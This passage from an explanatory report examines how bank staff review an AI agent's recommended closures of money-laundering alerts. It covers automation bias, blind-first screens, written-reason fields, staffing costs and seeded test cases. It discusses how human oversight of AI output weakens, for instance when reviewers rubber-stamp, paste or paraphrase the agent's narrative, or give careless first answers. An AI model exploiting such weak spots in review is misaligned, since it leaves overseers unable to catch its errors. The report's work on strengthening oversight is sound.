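| Much better agent | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The catch rates are assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to other rates. The bank now misses two cases a day, so an agent that made fewer than two wrong closures a day would reduce the misses even if reviewers caught none. If it made three, reviewers would have to catch at least a third of them, or the bank would miss more cases with the better agent than it does now.

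A falling catch rate is therefore not always bad, so a manager should also look at the number of missed cases. With the much better agent, the ten reviewers would catch 50 wrong closures a year instead of 500. The bank could reasonably ask whether it still needs all ten reviewers for this work.

A good agent may suddenly get worse, for instance after a software update or when launderers change their methods. If the much better agent went back to four wrong closures a day and reviewers still caught only 20 percent, the bank would miss 3.2 cases a day, more than it does now. Parasuraman and colleagues tested something similar in 1992 by switching off the automatic system for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with a constant system became more watchful but never caught up with the others. A decline in an agent's work would be harder to notice than a complete failure, because the agent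 would keep producing tidy files.

### From baggage scanners to case files

None of these experiments asked people to read case files. In a typical vigilance test the signal is brief, so someone who looks away for a moment can miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader chooses to move on. An alert does too, so a reviewer whose mind wanders can read the page again, and the vigilance decrement should do less harm in a bank than at a radar screen. But reviewers who set their own pace can also decide to stop early, and a tight case target encourages them to.

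In a second experiment in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people only one task, watching the automatic system, and they caught its failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability was constant. This is fairly reassuring for alert reviewers, who also do one task at a time. However, Romeo and Conti report that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, particularly when a machine's work is hard to check. Reviewing an alert, such as working out why a café banked $37,000 in eight days, is much harder than watching a gauge.

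Baggage screeners also learn what guns and knives look like, and any in the bag will be in the image. Wrong closures don't all look alike, and the fact that would reveal one may be missing from the file. Low sensitivity could therefore be a bigger part of the problem in alert review than in baggage screening.

The most serious doubt about the comparison concerns feedback. In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80 or 20 percent of the images. The 106 people who were told after each answer whether they were right missed a larger share of the Ts when Ts were rare, as in earlier studies. Another 98 people, who got no feedback, did not miss significantly more when Ts were rare, and they raised more false alarms. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence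 on perceptual decisions*, had already found that when people judge one item at a time, feedback affects whether rarity makes them stricter or looser.

Feedback probably makes reviewers less willing to escalate, because the only mistakes they hear about are needless escalations. When Level 2 finds nothing wrong with an escalated customer, the reviewer may well hear about it, but nobody reports back on a customer whose alert the reviewer wrongly closed. Neither experiment tested this one-sided feedback. Cox's result might suggest that rarity will instead make reviewers escalate too much, since they rarely learn whether a closure was right. But Cox's targets were much more common, at one image in five compared with one closure in 225 at the bank.

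The prevalence effect is a good reason to test a bank's reviewers, but nobody can work out their catch rate from the published miss rates.

### Breaks, rotation and mixed queues

The evidence that breaks help people catch more errors is mixed. Buser cites several earlier studies in which breaks improved performance on various detection tasks. But when Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) had students inspect X-ray images, different break schedules made no difference. Breaks didn't affect detection in Buser's own laboratory test either, where one group rested for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of screening and the other worked for a full hour. The screeners without breaks reported more distress, however, and an hour in a laboratory can't show how months of such work would affect them. A bank has good reason to give reviewers breaks for their own sake, but it should not count the breaks as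 a control against missed cases.

Rotation has even less support. Leigh Coney, the consultant quoted by American Banker, suggests moving the review of AI output between teams, but cites no test of the idea in that article. If monotony causes the decline in attention, a change of work might help, but the flight simulator experiment varied the machine's reliability, not the people's tasks. Rotation also has a drawback, because a reviewer who has just moved from personal accounts to small businesses may not know a café's normal takings for July.

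A bank might also mix recommended escalations with recommended closures, so that reviewers regularly see suspicious customers and stay alert to them, but the available evidence is discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Adding common targets to the search did not help, and neither did forcing people to answer more slowly or having two people search together. A minimum time per alert or a second signature may therefore achieve little if reviewers respond as the people in those experiments did.

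The only attempt that worked interrupted the search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. To create such periods, a bank would need alerts whose right answers it knows, either test cases planted in the queue or closures that someone has re-reviewed.

Sorting the closures by risk may be more useful than mixing the queue. Suppose the bank can identify 100 recommended closures a day that resemble the agent's past mistakes, and these include two of the day's four wrong closures. One in 50 of this group is wrong, compared with one in 400 of the other 800. If a miss is still as bad as 50 needless escalations, the required evidence ratio is about 1 for the risky closures and 8 for the rest. Reviewers could then spend more time on the risky group and act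 on weaker doubts there. They would probably miss more of the errors in the other 800, where wrong closures would be even rarer than before. The overall benefit depends on how well the bank can predict the agent's mistakes, which it can learn only from errors somebody has already found.

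## Choosing when the reviewer sees the verdict

A bank that sorts its closures by risk may still print "recommend closure" at the top of every file, so the reviewer reads the answer before opening a record. The bank could show the verdict later, or withhold it until the reviewer has recorded an outcome. In several experiments, people who judged a case before seeing advice followed wrong advice less often, but they also tended to make less use of good advice. A reviewer who works without the agent's conclusion also needs more time for each alert.

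### Five designs for the screen

The table shows how five designs would present the café's alert, from the least strict to the strictest.

| Design | What the reviewer sees first | When the verdict appears |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict at once | The alert, the evidence, the agent's narrative and "recommend closure" | Immediately |
| Verdict on request | The alert, the evidence and a button marked "show recommendation" | When the reviewer clicks the button |
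| Verdict after a delay | The alert, the evidence and a notice that a recommendation will follow | After a set time, such as 30 seconds |
| Blind-first review | The alert, the evidence and two buttons, "close" and "escalate", with neither selected | After the reviewer records an outcome, which they may then revise |
| Two independent reviews | The same screen as in blind-first review, shown separately to two reviewers | Only to a third person, who settles the case if the two disagree |

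A reviewer can easily get around a button by clicking it at once, or a delay by looking at something else for 30 seconds. In blind-first review, the reviewer must record an answer before seeing the agent's verdict. The bank can then see whether the reviewer changed that answer after reading the verdict.

The strictest design takes less staff time if the agent counts as one of the two reviewers. A person judges the café's alert without ever seeing the agent's verdict, and the software compares the two outcomes. If both are "close", the alert closes, and if they differ, a colleague decides.

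### What the narrative gives away

Hiding the verdict achieves little if the reviewer can still see the narrative. A reviewer who reads that the café's deposits "are in line with its usual summer trade" can tell that the agent recommends closure. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises designs that withhold a machine's decision but show its explanation, because the explanation covers only the decision the machine made. A narrative written to support closure won't show the reviewer what would support escalation.

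Showing only part of the explanation is not clearly a good compromise either. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts. All of them saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that people relied on wrong suggestions less with a partial explanation than with none, and least with a full one.

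A properly blind screen for the café would show why the software issued the alert, the four deposits with their dates and branches, the statements for this July and last July, the customer's file and any earlier alerts. It would also need a search box for other accounts. It would leave out the narrative, any risk score and anything the agent has highlighted. The agent could still fetch the records, but the bank should decide in advance which records to include for each type of alert, because the agent's choice of evidence could steer the reviewer even without a verdict.

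The bank also has to hide the verdict on both kinds of alert. If it hid only recommended closures, reviewers would soon learn that a missing verdict means "close". Even when the verdict is completely hidden, reviewers can usually guess it because they know that the agent recommends closing nine alerts in ten.

### Experiments on judging first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three measures of this kind, which psychologists call cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer. In the study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

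Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer first. The table combines these last three groups, whose results did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
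| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing measures more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people working alone still did much better on the same meals. Performance across all meals barely changed. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the measures also made people rely less on the AI when it was right.

Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the simple ones. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use them again, though those differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse on the meals that the AI got wrong. A bank that asks its reviewers which screen they prefer may therefore choose the one that protects least against the AI's mistakes.

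Trained professionals reacted less strongly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI marked a finding as present, the first group agreed 71 percent of the time and the second 65 percent. Almost all of this difference came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. On critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent.

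When the AI had not marked a finding, radiologists who saw its results from the start still reported one in 7 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for those who judged first. That difference could well be due to chance. This comparison matters more to a bank because a recommended closure is like an X-ray on which the AI has marked nothing. Blind-first review may therefore help reviewers reject needless escalations more than it helps them catch wrong closures. However, an agent's closure also comes with a written argument, which may sway reviewers more than a missing mark does.

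The strongest protection appeared in a test where the advice did come as a written argument. In Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

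When the advice was misleading, the odds of getting both the plan and the reason right were 1.9 times as high for trainees who had answered before seeing it. If 40 percent of the other trainees were right, about 56 percent of those who answered first would be. When the advice was good, answering first appeared to lower the odds by 18 percent. This result was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a 40 percent reduction to a 13 percent increase, so answering first could still make trainees less likely to be right when the advice is good.

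Other experiments found little effect. Fogliato and colleagues report that Green and Chen (2019) saw only marginal gains in accuracy when people recorded a prediction before seeing the AI's. Fogliato and other researchers had found no difference in a similar test in 2021.

### Pointing out what to check

An agent could also tell the reviewer what deserves attention without recommending an outcome. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two kinds of help with about 300 chess players, 36 of whom held master titles. At critical moments, the AI either showed the best move or only warned that the position was important.

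Both kinds of help were better than none. Revealing the move improved that move the most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. A warning improved the immediate move less, but players also did better on later moves. Expert players got over 70 percent of the benefit of a revealed move from a warning alone, while weaker players benefited less from warnings.

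The chess AI was highly accurate, so this test shows little about how well people resist wrong advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who chose whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of AI gave only a descriptive flag, their decisions remained unbiased, as they were without the AI.

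In the café's case, the agent could write "cash deposits at three branches" or "no search for the owner's other accounts" and leave out the verdict. The second note would be especially useful, but the agent would have to keep track of which searches it had skipped. If the agent wrote no notes on most harmless alerts, reviewers would also learn to read an empty list as a recommendation to close.

### Why the results differ

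Forcing people to think does not always work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested three such measures on 373 people who made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. None reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced. *Who Does What?*, an article on the roles people give to language models, mentions research suggesting that such measures may sometimes make automation bias worse.

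Motivation probably explains part of the difference. The measures in the psychiatric test failed particularly among participants with a low need for cognition, the psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys demanding thought. In the meal experiment, forcing helped participants with low and high need for cognition find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those with a high need also became significantly better at the complete task of choosing a replacement. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people with a high need for cognition also benefit more from explanations without a recommendation.

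A bank cannot assume that all its investigators enjoy hard thinking, and a strict case target gives even those who do a reason to hurry. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate such measures better than consumers. That is plausible, but the veterinary radiologists were professionals and did not like judging first. Those who did so found the AI useful on 17 percent of the images, compared with 36 percent for colleagues who saw its results from the start, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

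Judging a case before seeing the AI's verdict seems to matter most when the case is doubtful. On findings that experts often dispute, radiologists who saw the AI's mark from the start agreed with it 73 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who judged first. On easier findings there was practically no difference. But if a case is so hard that the reviewer can only guess, the guess provides little basis for rejecting a confident verdict.

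The reviewer must also make a real first judgment. Yan's trainees had to choose a reason as well as a plan, so they had to think about the evidence before they saw the advice. In the X-ray experiment, the form started with every finding set to "no" and a likelihood of zero, and the radiologists left about three-quarters of the likelihoods at zero. Many of those answers were surely correct, but nobody can tell which ones a radiologist had considered. A blind-first screen with "close" already selected would have the same problem.

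People can also become attached to a first answer. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's results, or about one in 20 of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. They were also less likely to ask for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The AI was 94 percent accurate and the radiologists were 90 percent accurate, so many of the changes they declined would have been improvements. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, similarly found that psychologists trusted an AI's advice on patients more and accepted it more often when it matched their own judgment.

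### What each design would cost

The staffing formula shows how much reviewer time each design needs. Blind-first review takes 12 minutes per alert because the reviewer works from the evidence alone. Suppose reviewers working this way escalate 70 percent of the alerts that should be escalated and 5 percent of the harmless ones. If their errors are unrelated to the agent's, they will disagree with it on about 120 alerts a day. Two reviewers who work separately will disagree with each other on about 110. A colleague needs another 12 minutes to settle each disagreement.

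| Design | Minutes of review a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict at once, at the present pace | 4,200 | 10 |
| Verdict after 30 seconds, if reviewers sit idle | 4,700 | 12 |
| Blind-first on a random tenth, present pace for the rest | 4,980 | 12 |
| Verdict at once, with the evidence opened | 8,400 | 20 |
| Blind-first on a random tenth, evidence opened for the rest | 8,760 | 21 |
| Blind-first on all alerts | 12,000 | 29 |
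| One blind reviewer and the agent, a colleague settling differences | 13,440 | 32 |
| Two blind reviewers, a third settling differences | 25,320 | 61 |

Showing the verdict on request takes no more reviewer time than showing it at once if reviewers always click immediately, and up to as much as blind-first review if they never do. The figure of 29 leaves out the time to read the verdict afterwards. At a minute per alert, the bank would need 31. But if the agent fetched the records for the blind screen and cut the time to ten minutes, the bank would need 24.

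In the X-ray experiment, judging first took no extra time, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. A bank should not expect the same, because every radiologist had to look at the X-ray anyway, while much of the time an agent saves comes from letting the reviewer read a summary instead of the full records.

### Measuring influence with a random tenth

Blind-first review on a random tenth of alerts needs only two more people than the hypothetical bank employs now. It protects few alerts directly, because only one wrong closure in ten will fall in the sample. Its main use is to measure how much seeing the verdict changes reviewers' decisions.

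Each day, the bank's software picks 100 of the 1,000 alerts at random and hides the agent's conclusions on them. The agent has recommended closing about 90 of these. Because the selection is random, those 90 should contain the same mix of easy, hard and wrongly judged cases as the other 810 alerts the agent recommended closing. Any large difference in how often reviewers escalate the two groups must then come from how they review them.

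Suppose that after 20 working days, reviewers have escalated 95 of the 1,800 closures they judged without seeing the verdict (5.3 percent) and 243 of the 16,200 where they saw it (1.5 percent). Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so the bank could conclude that reviewers who see "recommend closure" escalate less than a third as often as they would without it.

The comparison has to use the answers reviewers give before they see the agent's verdict. The revisions they make afterward are a second measure, of how much the verdict influences them. If reviewers escalate 95 of the agent's closures when reviewing blind and withdraw 60 of those escalations after seeing the verdict, they evidently give the agent's opinion a lot of weight.

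Part of the gap could come from time, because reviewers get 12 minutes for a blind alert and 4.2 minutes for any other. To separate the effect of time from the effect of seeing the verdict, the bank could pick another 100 alerts a day at random, show reviewers the verdict and allow 12 minutes for each. This would take 14 reviewers for the length of the test. Reviewers may also take extra care with blind alerts because they can tell that the bank is watching those alerts more closely.

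Fewer doubts are not necessarily worse, because most doubts about this agent's closures are unfounded. The bank also needs to know how many escalations Level 2 upholds, and the Level 2 investigators shouldn't know which alerts were reviewed blind. Measuring this takes longer than counting doubts. If reviewers catch 70 percent of wrong closures blind and 45 percent with the verdict on screen, after half a year they will have caught about 35 of 50 in the blind tenth and about 200 of 450 in the rest. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference only around then.

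### Objections to blind-first review

Cost is the most obvious difficulty. At the same catch rates, blind-first review of every alert would catch one more wrong closure a day than a team of 20 that opens the evidence but sees the verdict. It would take nine extra reviewers, who would cost $900,000 a year at $100,000 each, or $3,600 for each extra case caught. The bank can test whether this is worthwhile by starting with the random tenth. If the blind reviewers catch no more than the others, the bank has no reason to pay to extend blind-first review to every alert.

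A supplier could fairly object that blind-first review wastes good advice. If reviewers changed their first answers as rarely as the radiologists did, they would find about 28 of the day's 40 suspicious alerts, roughly as many as without the agent. They would miss nearly 12 a day, compared with four if they signed all the agent's verdicts without reading them.

Even a small loss of this kind matters when advice is nearly always right. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who judged first were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the others. When the AI was right, the figures were 94 and 96 percent. If the same differences applied to the 900 recommended closures, reviewers would catch about one more wrong closure every six days and escalate about 18 more harmless alerts every day. The experiment was too small to make these figures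 reliable, but they show that a bank can lose more than it gains by having reviewers judge first.

The bank can avoid most of the loss by having a colleague decide whenever a reviewer's first answer differs from the agent's on whether to close or escalate an alert. For this reason, counting the agent as one of two independent reviewers may be better than blind-first review with a right to revise, although it needs 32 reviewers instead of 29. In the random tenth, colleagues would have to settle about 12 disagreements a day, which would take nearly two and a half hours and require a 13th reviewer. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement, so the bank would have to check whether the colleagues' decisions are any better.

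Reviewers may also give careless first answers. Someone could choose "close" on every blind alert, wait for the verdict and switch to "escalate" whenever the agent recommends it. The outcomes would be the same as if the reviewer had signed everything unread. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) warn in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* that compulsory checks in accounting can similarly become ceremonial.

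Careless first answers are at least easier to detect than careless signatures. With 12 reviewers and 100 blind alerts a day, each reviewer judges about 167 in 20 working days. On the assumptions above, a typical reviewer would escalate about 13 of them at first, so one who escalated none would stand out. If a colleague settles the disagreements, the bank doesn't need to show the first reviewer the verdict, so a careless reviewer can't use it to correct the answer. The case target has to credit the full 12 minutes for a blind alert, or the bank will encourage careless answers.

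### Whether banks do this

None of the public accounts of alert-review agents described earlier documents a bank using blind-first review. The FIS and Genpact products, as described, show the reviewer the verdict at once. Banks rarely publish the details of their review screens, so some may well use blind-first review.

Huang and colleagues propose a procedure for similar work in accounting. The accountant records an independent estimate, sees the AI's answer with links to its sources, checks the evidence and reasoning, and then documents a conclusion. The researchers have not tested whether this improves accountants' judgment, and they caution that accountants can anchor on their own early mistakes. A bank could use the same order of steps for its alerts, but it would have to test whether reviewers catch more wrongly closed alerts.

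## Requiring written reasons

The accounting procedure that Huang and colleagues propose includes a signed note explaining which of the AI's advice the accountant accepted and which they rejected. A bank could do something similar by adding a reasons field that reviewers must fill in before they sign, without changing when they see the verdict.

How much requiring written reasons helps depends on what reviewers have to write. Most reviewers could justify closing the café's alert in a sentence without opening a record, and the agent's narrative already contains such a sentence.

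### What the field is for

A bank may want written reasons to make the reviewer think, to leave evidence for a later check, or to make someone answerable for the decision, and these aims require different fields on the sign-off form.

The field makes reviewers think only if they have to fill it in before deciding and can't find the answer in the agent's file. The bank doesn't need to keep the answers, and keeping them may do harm if reviewers start writing what they would want an examiner to read instead of their real doubts.

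A colleague who checks the closure later mainly needs to know which records the reviewer opened and what they showed. A date, a figure and a link are enough. Most banks can design this part for their own use, because regulators generally don't require it.

Accountability depends less on the written-reasons field than on who reads it. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, an explicit duty, from accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions to others. Signing a closure makes the reviewer responsible for it, but the field adds no accountability if nobody reads the reasons. A supervisor who discussed a few closures with each reviewer every week could create some accountability without the field.

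### Whether answerable people check more

Wilkins, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people who had to account for their performance made fewer errors of omission and commission when they monitored an automated system. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students who used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated battle. The aid was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

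Pilots responded differently in *Automation Bias*, where Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link in both students and pilots, though some of the pilots may have been in both studies.

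This link is weaker evidence than it looks, because being careful may lead people both to feel accountable and to check more. The pilots' result is also more relevant to a bank. Pilots already answer for their flying, so a researcher's instructions may have added little accountability, and bank investigators who sign their names to decisions every day could react the same way.

Wilkins also ran a small experiment in which 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about their decisions afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared resources differently and got different scores, even though no researcher was supervising them. They did not differ significantly in how ready they felt to justify their decisions, so it is unclear whether accountability caused the differences. Nobody knows how long such effects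 last. Most of the experiments were short, whereas a reviewer on the hypothetical team signs about 25,000 alerts a year.

Wilkins reports that Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability between people and found the greatest benefits when participants knew before deciding that they would have to account for their decision, and did not know the audience. A permanent reasons field meets the first condition, since every reviewer knows about it before opening the alert. It usually fails the second, because reviewers know their supervisor and can guess whether the supervisor would prefer a short queue or careful reviews. The bank could have a randomly chosen colleague from another team read the reasons instead.

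Researchers also distinguish accountability for how a person decided from accountability for the result. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, asks which produces more accurate judgments and whether the answer depends on the task. For alerts, the bank has little choice but to hold reviewers accountable for how they decided. It rarely learns that a closure was wrong, so judging reviewers by results would mostly mean blaming them for needless escalations. A supervisor can still ask which statement the reviewer opened and what it showed. However, reviewers may learn to carry out whatever steps are easiest to describe.

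### Questions about an AI's plan

In an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, the AI presented a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had put an error into three of the plans, for example by leaving out an essential step, and the corresponding drafts repeated the error.

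Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any questions assigned to their group, then rated it again and wrote feedback. One group picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, either from a list or in their own words. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and the fourth answered neither.

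The researchers measured overreliance as the share of flawed work that participants accepted. It was lowest in the group asked about assumptions and highest in the "what if" group, a statistically significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from the one without questions, so the evidence that either question works better than none is weaker.

A second analysis makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimate that the assumptions group judged the work correctly 33 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for people with no questions and 58 percent for the "what if" group. This reverses the unadjusted order, although the researchers call the two consistent. The adjusted figures also imply that the flawed tasks were easier to judge than the sound ones, but participants did worse on the flawed tasks.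 Both contradictions would disappear if the percentages were shares of wrong answers, so the researchers may have labelled the outcome backwards. Until they clarify the labelling, the experiment isn't a sound basis for a bank to choose a question.

Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with 12 other people are more useful for designing a field for written reasons. Both kinds of question often led people to return to source material they had skipped. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. When asked about assumptions, the participant noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information the task had not provided.

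For the café, a reviewer might answer that the agent assumed the owner has only one account, which would point directly to the missing search. But people are poor judges of which questions help them. In the main experiment, participants who answered both questions rated them more helpful than the other groups rated theirs, yet they did not rely on flawed work significantly less.

### Five fields for the café's alert

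Suppose the agent recommends closing the café's alert because its July deposits match its usual summer trade. The table shows what a reviewer might enter in five different fields. The writing times are assumptions.

| Field | Possible entry | Can the reviewer fill it in without opening a record? | Time to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset list | "Consistent with customer profile" | Yes | 3 seconds |
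| Free text | "Seasonal business, no concerns" | Yes | 15 seconds |
| The document that would have changed your mind | "Last July's statement, if takings had been much lower" | Yes | 20 seconds |
| A required fact that is not in the agent's summary | "Largest cash deposit last July: $12,150" | No, unless they guess | 10 seconds, plus the search |
| A short case for the opposite outcome | "Four deposits just under $10,000, at three branches, with no rise in card payments" | Partly | 2 minutes |

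A preset list is quick to use, and its answers are easy to count, so a manager can see which explanations are common. It is also the easiest to misuse, as the preset reasons at CommunityBank of Texas showed. Participants in the assumptions experiment could also choose from a list, but that list was about one step of one plan. A bank's list has to fit thousands of customers, so its options can hardly refer to any one customer.

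Free text lets a reviewer mention something nobody anticipated, such as the roadworks outside the café. But it doesn't require any particular information, and a tired reviewer will probably write a phrase that fits every alert.

The third field prompts the reviewer to think about what evidence would matter, which is close to the test for rubber-stamping. But a reviewer can name last July's statement without looking at it, and after a week most entries on cash alerts would probably name the same document. The bank could improve the field by also asking what the document showed.

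A required fact is the only one of the five that reliably makes the reviewer look something up. The bank can set it by type of alert, and for deposits near the reporting threshold it might ask for the largest cash deposit in the same month last year. That figure is informative because an owner who openly banked $12,150 last July was evidently not avoiding reports then. Software can easily check the entry against the bank's records. If the bank lets reviewers choose the fact, some will copy an easy one, such as the café's postcode. The bank should vary the question, because reviewers who always get the same one may look up that figure and nothing else. It also has to keep the answer out of the agent's file.

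Requiring reviewers to argue for the opposite outcome addresses a different failure. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a machine without looking at accessible evidence against it from people who know of such evidence and follow the machine anyway. Requiring a fact can help the first group, but it does little for a reviewer who has seen the three branches and the flat card payments and still defers to the agent. Having to use those facts to argue for escalation may make them harder to dismiss.

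But this argument will be wrong for 896 of the 900 closures the agent recommends each day. Reviewers who have to invent a case for suspicion that often will probably settle on a weak one they can reuse. They can always take part of it from the alert, which includes the reason the software flagged the customer. The bank's lawyers may also dislike keeping hundreds of files a day in which a reviewer argued for suspicion and then closed the case.

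None of the experiments above compared these five fields or tested any of them on alert reviewers. For routine closures, a required fact seems the best choice because the bank can check it easily. Requiring a case for the opposite outcome is better reserved for a small number of risky closures.

### A bad entry and a good one

Suppose that closing the café's alert is the right decision. One reviewer writes:

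> Cash deposits reviewed. Activity is consistent with the customer's seasonal business. No suspicious activity identified.

Another closes the same alert and writes:

> Last July: $35,200 cash in the same eight days, two deposits over $10,000. No other accounts under owner's name.

The reviewer could have written the first entry about almost any shop that is busy in summer, and it would read the same if last July's takings had been $12,000. The second entry would have to change if the records were different, and a colleague can check it in a few minutes or discover that the reviewer never searched for other accounts. An examiner in a hurry might still prefer the first, which is about as long and sounds more official.

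The second entry doesn't prove that the reviewer judged the case well. They might have found the right figures but overlooked the three branches. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about accounting, where a process that others can audit may still produce poor judgments. Supervisors should therefore avoid grading entries on style or length, because reviewers would quickly learn to write good entries, which is easier than reviewing alerts well.

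### Reasons drafted by the agent

A supplier could offer to fill in the reasons field automatically. The agent has already written a narrative, so it can shorten that to two sentences for the reviewer to approve. This would save most of the writing time and produce specific, well-worded entries with correct dates and amounts.

Letting the agent draft the reason would defeat all three purposes of the field. The reviewer would have one more text to accept and no extra reason to think. A colleague checking the closure later would learn what the agent had found, but not what the reviewer had looked at. A reviewer who had to explain the entry would be defending the agent's words. If the agent had missed the owner's second account, the drafted reason would omit it too, and the file would appear to contain a human judgment that agreed with the agent's.

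Reviewers can produce the same result themselves by pasting from the narrative or asking another chatbot to paraphrase it. Comparing the texts will catch direct copying but not a good paraphrase. A required fact is harder to fake this way if the chatbot can't access the bank's records.

The agent can still help with the field by attaching a link once the reviewer has named a record, or by correcting the spelling. It could also write the questions, as a language model did for the assumptions in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. But if the agent has no information about a second account, its questions may not cover one. Participants in that experiment could add an assumption of their own, and reviewers would need the same option.

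### What 30 seconds an alert costs

Writing a reason for each of its 1,000 daily alerts would take the hypothetical team 500 minutes a day, at 30 seconds per alert. That is the working time of 1.2 reviewers, or about $120,000 a year at $100,000 per reviewer. The estimate includes escalations because requiring reasons only when reviewers disagree would discourage disagreement.

If the bank adds the field without adding staff, reviewers will lose 30 seconds of the 4.2 minutes they now have for each alert. This 12 percent would probably come from their reading time. The estimate covers only the entry and a quick look at a linked record. Adding the two-minute search for other accounts to every closure would occupy more than four people. The team of 20 already has time for this search, so it can add a required fact with little extra work. For the present team of ten, a demanding field would mostly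 produce hurried or invented answers.

The bank can compare the cost of the field with the cost of a larger team. In the staffing example, a larger team that caught half of the agent's errors cost $3,400 per error caught. To match that, a $120,000 field would have to help reviewers catch about 35 more of the year's 1,000 wrong closures, a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the catch rate. This seems possible if the field makes reviewers open a record, but unlikely if they only pick a reason from a preset list.

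Such an improvement would be hard to prove. If half the team used the field for a year and the other half didn't, each half would receive about 500 wrong closures. Even if the bank found all of them, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.5 points about one time in five. A bank that adopts the field for every alert therefore relies partly on judgment.

The bank could reduce the cost by asking for reasons only where errors are more likely. Suppose, as before, that it can pick out 100 recommended closures a day that contain two of the four wrong ones. Writing reasons for these at 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes a day and cost about $12,000 a year, so on the same terms the requirement would be worthwhile if it helped reviewers catch just four more errors a year. Requiring an argument for the opposite outcome on all 100 would take 200 minutes a day.

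Reviewers might then assume that an alert without a field is safe. The bank can weaken that assumption by also adding the field to a few randomly chosen closures from the other 800.

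## Planting test cases in the queue

After a bank adds a reasons field or lowers its case target, it can check whether reviewers catch more of the agent's errors. To do this, it plants closures it knows to be wrong and counts how many the reviewers overturn. It can't easily learn this from finished alerts, because nobody knows which of those closures were wrong.

A test case planted in the queue is called a seeded case, or seed. Airports have long tested their X-ray screeners in a similar way, and their experience shows what these tests can measure and how they go wrong.

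### Fake weapons on airport screens

In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag, then reveals the fake after the screener responds. Only the image changes, so nobody has to plant or remove a real weapon. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) called for a minimum and a maximum share of fake images, and for regular additions to the image library so that screeners would not learn to recognise the fakes. The European Commission kept the performance requirements secret.

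The hit rate is the share of fake threats that screeners find. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report an average hit rate of 88 percent at the European airport they studied. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass an image test before they return to work.

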